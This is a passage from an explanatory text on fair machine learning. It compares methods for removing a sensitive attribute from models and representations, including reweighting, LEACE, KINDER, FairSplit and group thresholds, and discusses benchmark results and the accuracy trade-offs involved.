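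### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

With labels for s, a developer can weaken its influence without separating any factors. The simplest method gives each training example the weight

P(s) · P(y) / P(s, y)

which makes s and y independent in the weighted data. In the earlier example with base rates of 70% and 30%, people from group A with y = 1 get a weight of 0.25/0.35 ≈ 0.71, and those with y = 0 get 0.25/0.15 ≈ 1.67. Group membership then no longer helps to predict y, so the predictor that reproduced s now follows the y-part of the code. The result is the same as after deleting the sensitive part, with a gap of 12 points instead of 100.

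In the lending example, y and s are already independent, so reweighting sets every weight to 1 and has no effect. The evidence about y is still mixed with information about s.

Other methods alter the features themselves. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) starts from an expert's division of the features into admissible and inadmissible. A postcode might be inadmissible because it correlates with race, but it could also carry legitimate information, such as that a town depends on a factory about to close. The method adds a hidden variable for this legitimate information, requires it to be independent of race, and adjusts the data so that the postcode influences the outcome only through this variable. The aim is similar to that of disentanglement, but the method needs data on the sensitive variable s and a causal diagram.

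A developer can instead change the training objective:

prediction error + λ · dependence between ŷ and s

Constraining a predictor directly is often the most direct way to reduce its fairness gap, but this does not reduce the gap in other predictors trained on the same representation. Adversarial training, which Zhao and Gordon used on the Adult data, constrains the representation instead.

Finally, a developer can leave the model unchanged and set a different threshold for each group. For instance, accepting the top half of each group by score gives almost exact parity. This method needs no retraining, but the system has to know every new person's group, and two people with the same score may get different decisions because of their group. The method is also hard to reconcile with the deletion requirement in Article 4a.

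### Erasing s from a finished code

Erasure methods use labels for s to find and remove sensitive directions from an existing code. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) changes the code as little as possible while giving every group the same average code. A linear classifier trained to predict s from the edited code does no better than one that ignores the code.

Labels for s make some disentangling unnecessary. In the mixed code (y + s, y − s), on which every single-threshold predictor failed in the earlier example, the two groups' averages differ by (1, −1). Removing that direction turns the code into (y, y), which makes the simplest predictor fair and always correct. Without labels, an encoder cannot determine which direction to remove.

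KINDER, the erasure method of Mogharabin and colleagues, extends this idea to non-linear traces of s. It passes the code through many cosine functions with random settings, averages the results for each group, and removes the directions in which the averages differ. The method needs labels only to find these directions, so the same transformation can then be applied to anyone, with or without a label.

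Mogharabin and colleagues compared the two methods on professional biographies and on tweets, using codes from the language model BERT. For each class, such as a profession, they measured the difference between groups in true positive rates:

| Method | Accuracy, biographies | Largest difference, biographies | Accuracy, tweets | Largest difference, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 80.9% | 47.3 points | 80.1% | 25.6 points |
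| LEACE | 80.7% | 45.2 points | 79.9% | 26.3 points |
| KINDER | 81.9% | 41.5 points | 79.2% | 16.7 points |

KINDER reduced the largest difference more than LEACE did on both data sets. But LEACE did slightly better on the biographies when the measure covered all professions, with a root-mean-square difference of 14.5 points against 15.2 for KINDER.

Erasure can also reduce the accuracy of the model that uses the representation. On hospital records, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 78.3% with LEACE and 80.6% with KINDER when a new linear classifier replaced the model's original final layers. Accuracy was 92.0% when KINDER was part of the model from the start of training. Part of the fall may reflect a different balance between common and rare outcomes, because the F1 score, which gives less credit for predicting the common outcome correctly, rose in all three cases.

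### FairSplit and seven other methods

Shkabrii and colleagues compared FairSplit with seven methods that use s during training. For each one, they reported the version with the smallest parity gap among those whose average precision on validation data was at least 95% of that achieved by ordinary training. In the table, "worst threshold" is the largest parity gap at any threshold, and "error rates" combines the differences in true and false positive rates.

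| Method | CelebA: parity gap | CelebA: average precision | Adult: parity gap | Adult: worst threshold | Adult: error rates | Adult: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.8 | 84.5 | 19.4 | 36.6 | 18.2 | 76.7 |
| AdvDebias (adversary) | 45.9 | 84.9 | 6.1 | 16.7 | 25.3 | 72.8 |
| FairMixup (blended examples) | 37.2 | 83.1 | 1.1 | 17.2 | 36.0 | 72.9 |
| DRAlign (aligned internal layers) | 31.7 | 80.3 | 0.7 | 19.8 | 37.8 | 73.6 |
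| HSIC(Y, S) (penalty on predictions) | 23.9 | 81.3 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 31.1 | 73.0 |
| DiffMCDP (penalty on predictions) | 20.4 | 80.6 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 28.4 | 73.6 |
| PRemover (independence penalty) | 25.1 | 80.6 | 3.6 | 19.1 | 26.9 | 74.5 |
| MMD-B-Fair (independence penalty) | 37.1 | 80.4 | 3.7 | 15.0 | 26.8 | 73.1 |
| FairSplit | 18.3 | 80.4 | 1.0 | 19.8 | 8.3 | 72.9 |

FairSplit has the smallest parity gap on CelebA, but only by about two points over DiffMCDP. On Adult, DRAlign has a slightly smaller gap than FairSplit. FairSplit does clearly worse on the worst-threshold measure, where the two penalties on predictions do best.

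Every method except FairSplit increased the differences in error rates on Adult. FairSplit's differences were small probably because it predicted a high income for very few people. The base rates differ by about 20 points, so a predictor can have a tiny parity gap and similar error rates only if it hardly distinguishes high earners from low earners at the threshold of 0.5. Shkabrii and colleagues note that FairSplit's scores cluster below this threshold. The scores still rank people well, as the average precision shows, but a developer who lowered the threshold to accept more people could face a gap of about 20 points.

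The comparison leaves out FFVAE, reweighting and separate thresholds. It therefore shows that splitting a latent code can compete with direct penalties, but not that it beats the simplest alternatives. The Adult dataset is also a questionable test. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which proposes a standard way to document fairness methods, cites work that found Adult unsuitable for comparing such methods.

### When removing s can improve accuracy

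Many papers present removing sensitive information from representations as a way to make models work better for disadvantaged groups. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that this cannot work if the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. Their criticism covers disentangling methods such as FFVAE.

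Suppose a model diagnoses skin lesions, and s is race. The photograph shows the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. There are two possibilities:

- If skin colour adds nothing to what the lesion reveals about the diagnosis, a well-trained model ignores it. Removal then has no effect.
- If skin colour does add information, removing it makes the diagnosis less accurate on similar test data.

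Removing information about the sensitive variable can improve accuracy only if that information is misleading and the pattern behind it disappears when the model is in use. Jones and colleagues describe three sources of such patterns: the disease may look different in each group, it may be more common in one group, or doctors may label patients differently depending on their group.

Researchers compared ordinary training with an adversarial method that removes information about the sensitive variable, s, in 660 training runs on X-rays, skin images and eye scans. When training and test data matched, removing s never clearly improved accuracy for either group. The researchers then added one kind of bias at a time to the training data and tested on data without it. Removing s raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group mainly when the added bias changed how its images looked and s was easy to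 predict from the images. When s was hard to predict, removing it made results substantially worse for both groups, perhaps because the signs of s and of the disease were closely mixed.

The proof assumes that ordinary training ignores irrelevant information, which requires unlimited data. A model trained on little data may rely on skin colour by chance, and disentangling without s was supposed to help in that case. The proof also concerns accuracy measured against the recorded labels, so it does not count against a developer who wants parity for its own sake because the labels reflect past discrimination.

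Parikh and colleagues extended the criticism from accuracy to fairness. They compared removing all dependence on s with removing only the dependence that remains among people with the same y. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

| Data set | What the code must be independent of | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
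|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Nothing (ordinary training) | 0.89 | 40 points | 28 points |
| Adult | s | 0.79 | 4 | 40 |
| Adult | s, given y | 0.86 | 17 | 8 |
| Dutch census | Nothing (ordinary training) | 0.90 | 30 | 5 |
| Dutch census | s | 0.71 | 1 | 31 |
| Dutch census | s, given y | 0.89 | 27 | 3 |
| Communities and Crime | Nothing (ordinary training) | 0.85 | 43 | 20 |
| Communities and Crime | s | 0.67 | 5 | 28 |
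| Communities and Crime | s, given y | 0.85 | 40 | 28 |

Full removal nearly closed the parity gap on all three data sets, but it lowered AUROC by 10 to 19 points and made error rates less equal. Many papers report much smaller losses for their methods. Parikh and colleagues suggest that this is because most of these methods fail to remove s, and any benefit comes from the extra penalty acting as a general restraint on the model. FairSplit's results are consistent with this, since a non-linear probe could still predict sex from its codes.

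Removing only the dependence within each value of y reduced accuracy much less than removing all of it. This conditional independence also still holds if the groups' base rates later change, whereas full independence does not. But enforcing it can hide real differences between patients. If one group's patients usually have a more severe form of a disease, the encoder has to give mild cases in one group the same codes as severe cases in the other.

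### Results from independent benchmarks

Independent comparisons are valuable because researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. *MEDFAIR* (2022) compared disentangling methods and other interventions with ordinary training on medical images. According to Jones and colleagues, it found no consistent improvement over ordinary training and no statistically meaningful differences between the methods that remove s from a code. The proof above helps explain this result, because most such benchmarks split one data set at random into training and test data.

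The Fair Fairness Benchmark, *FFB* (2023), provides common code and data preparation for methods that change the training objective. Shkabrii and colleagues followed its procedure. *FFB* reports several measures of accuracy because a single one can mislead when the recorded outcomes are biased. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) criticise *FFB* in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* for including mainly older methods and tuning them too little.

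Tan and colleagues' benchmark, NH-Fair, covers seven image data sets. They first tuned ordinary training thoroughly and chose the model whose accuracy for each group came closest to the best observed for that group. They then looked for versions of the other methods that narrowed the accuracy gap between groups without lowering accuracy for either. Most specialised methods did not reliably beat the tuned baseline. The choice of optimiser (the algorithm that updates the model) and its learning rate affected both fairness and accuracy, which supports the suspicion that weak baselines explain part of NPAD's success.

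Data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images, did better, consistently reducing differences between groups without lowering accuracy. The training needs no labels for s, but Tan and colleagues used group labels to choose among the trained models. Their selection rule also favours methods that improve accuracy over methods designed for parity, since parity usually requires some errors when base rates differ. None of the methods they list learns a disentangled code without s.

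Large pretrained models do not remove the need for such methods. Tan and colleagues found that models which process both images and text were more accurate on average than specialised models, but their performance differed between groups about as much. They also found that larger versions were only slightly fairer.

On tabular data, the main concern is who is made worse off. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) finds that existing methods often help the disadvantaged group but significantly harm the other. It therefore tests a version of one leading method that changes predictions only for the disadvantaged group. Across 32 tasks, the disadvantaged group did about as well as under the original method, and the other group did better. Like separate thresholds, this version requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.

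A code that passes a test on one target may fail on another. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) trained codes with one target and then used them to predict others. When the new target was only weakly related to the original, performance fell for all methods, and on health insurance data some codes meant to be fair led to larger parity gaps than an ordinary code. FairSplit's success with a second target may therefore not extend to targets unrelated to the first.

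### Choosing a method by what is known about s

| Situation | Methods available | What they can promise | What they cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| s is unknown, and some groups get less accurate predictions | DRO, adversarial reweighting, resampling of rare examples, data augmentation | DRO limits the average loss of every group above a chosen size. The others offer no guarantee. | DRO and adversarial reweighting can lower accuracy for other people, and DRO is sensitive to wrong labels. None of them controls the parity gap. |
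| s is unknown, and the aim is parity | Disentangled code, selected by agreement between encoders or by accuracy | Fair predictions if y and s are independent, the encoder separates them, and the predictor ignores s | Training many encoders and possibly losing detail. Nobody can confirm the result without data on s. |
| Only proxies for s are available | SRCVAE, H-SAL, NPAD | Less influence of s, as far as the proxies capture it | Some accuracy, and new inferences about people who did not disclose s |
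| s is available for training, for one predictor | Reweighting, adversarial training, penalties on predictions | A smaller gap, which the developer can measure | Accuracy, especially when base rates differ. Each new predictor needs its own correction. |
| s is available for training, and others will reuse the code | FFVAE, FairSplit, LEACE, KINDER | Protection against some predictors, such as linear ones for LEACE | Accuracy on targets related to s, and a new check for every target |
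| s is available for every new person | Separate thresholds | Parity or equal true positive rates, almost exactly, while the population stays the same | Sensitive data at every decision, and different treatment of people with equal scores |
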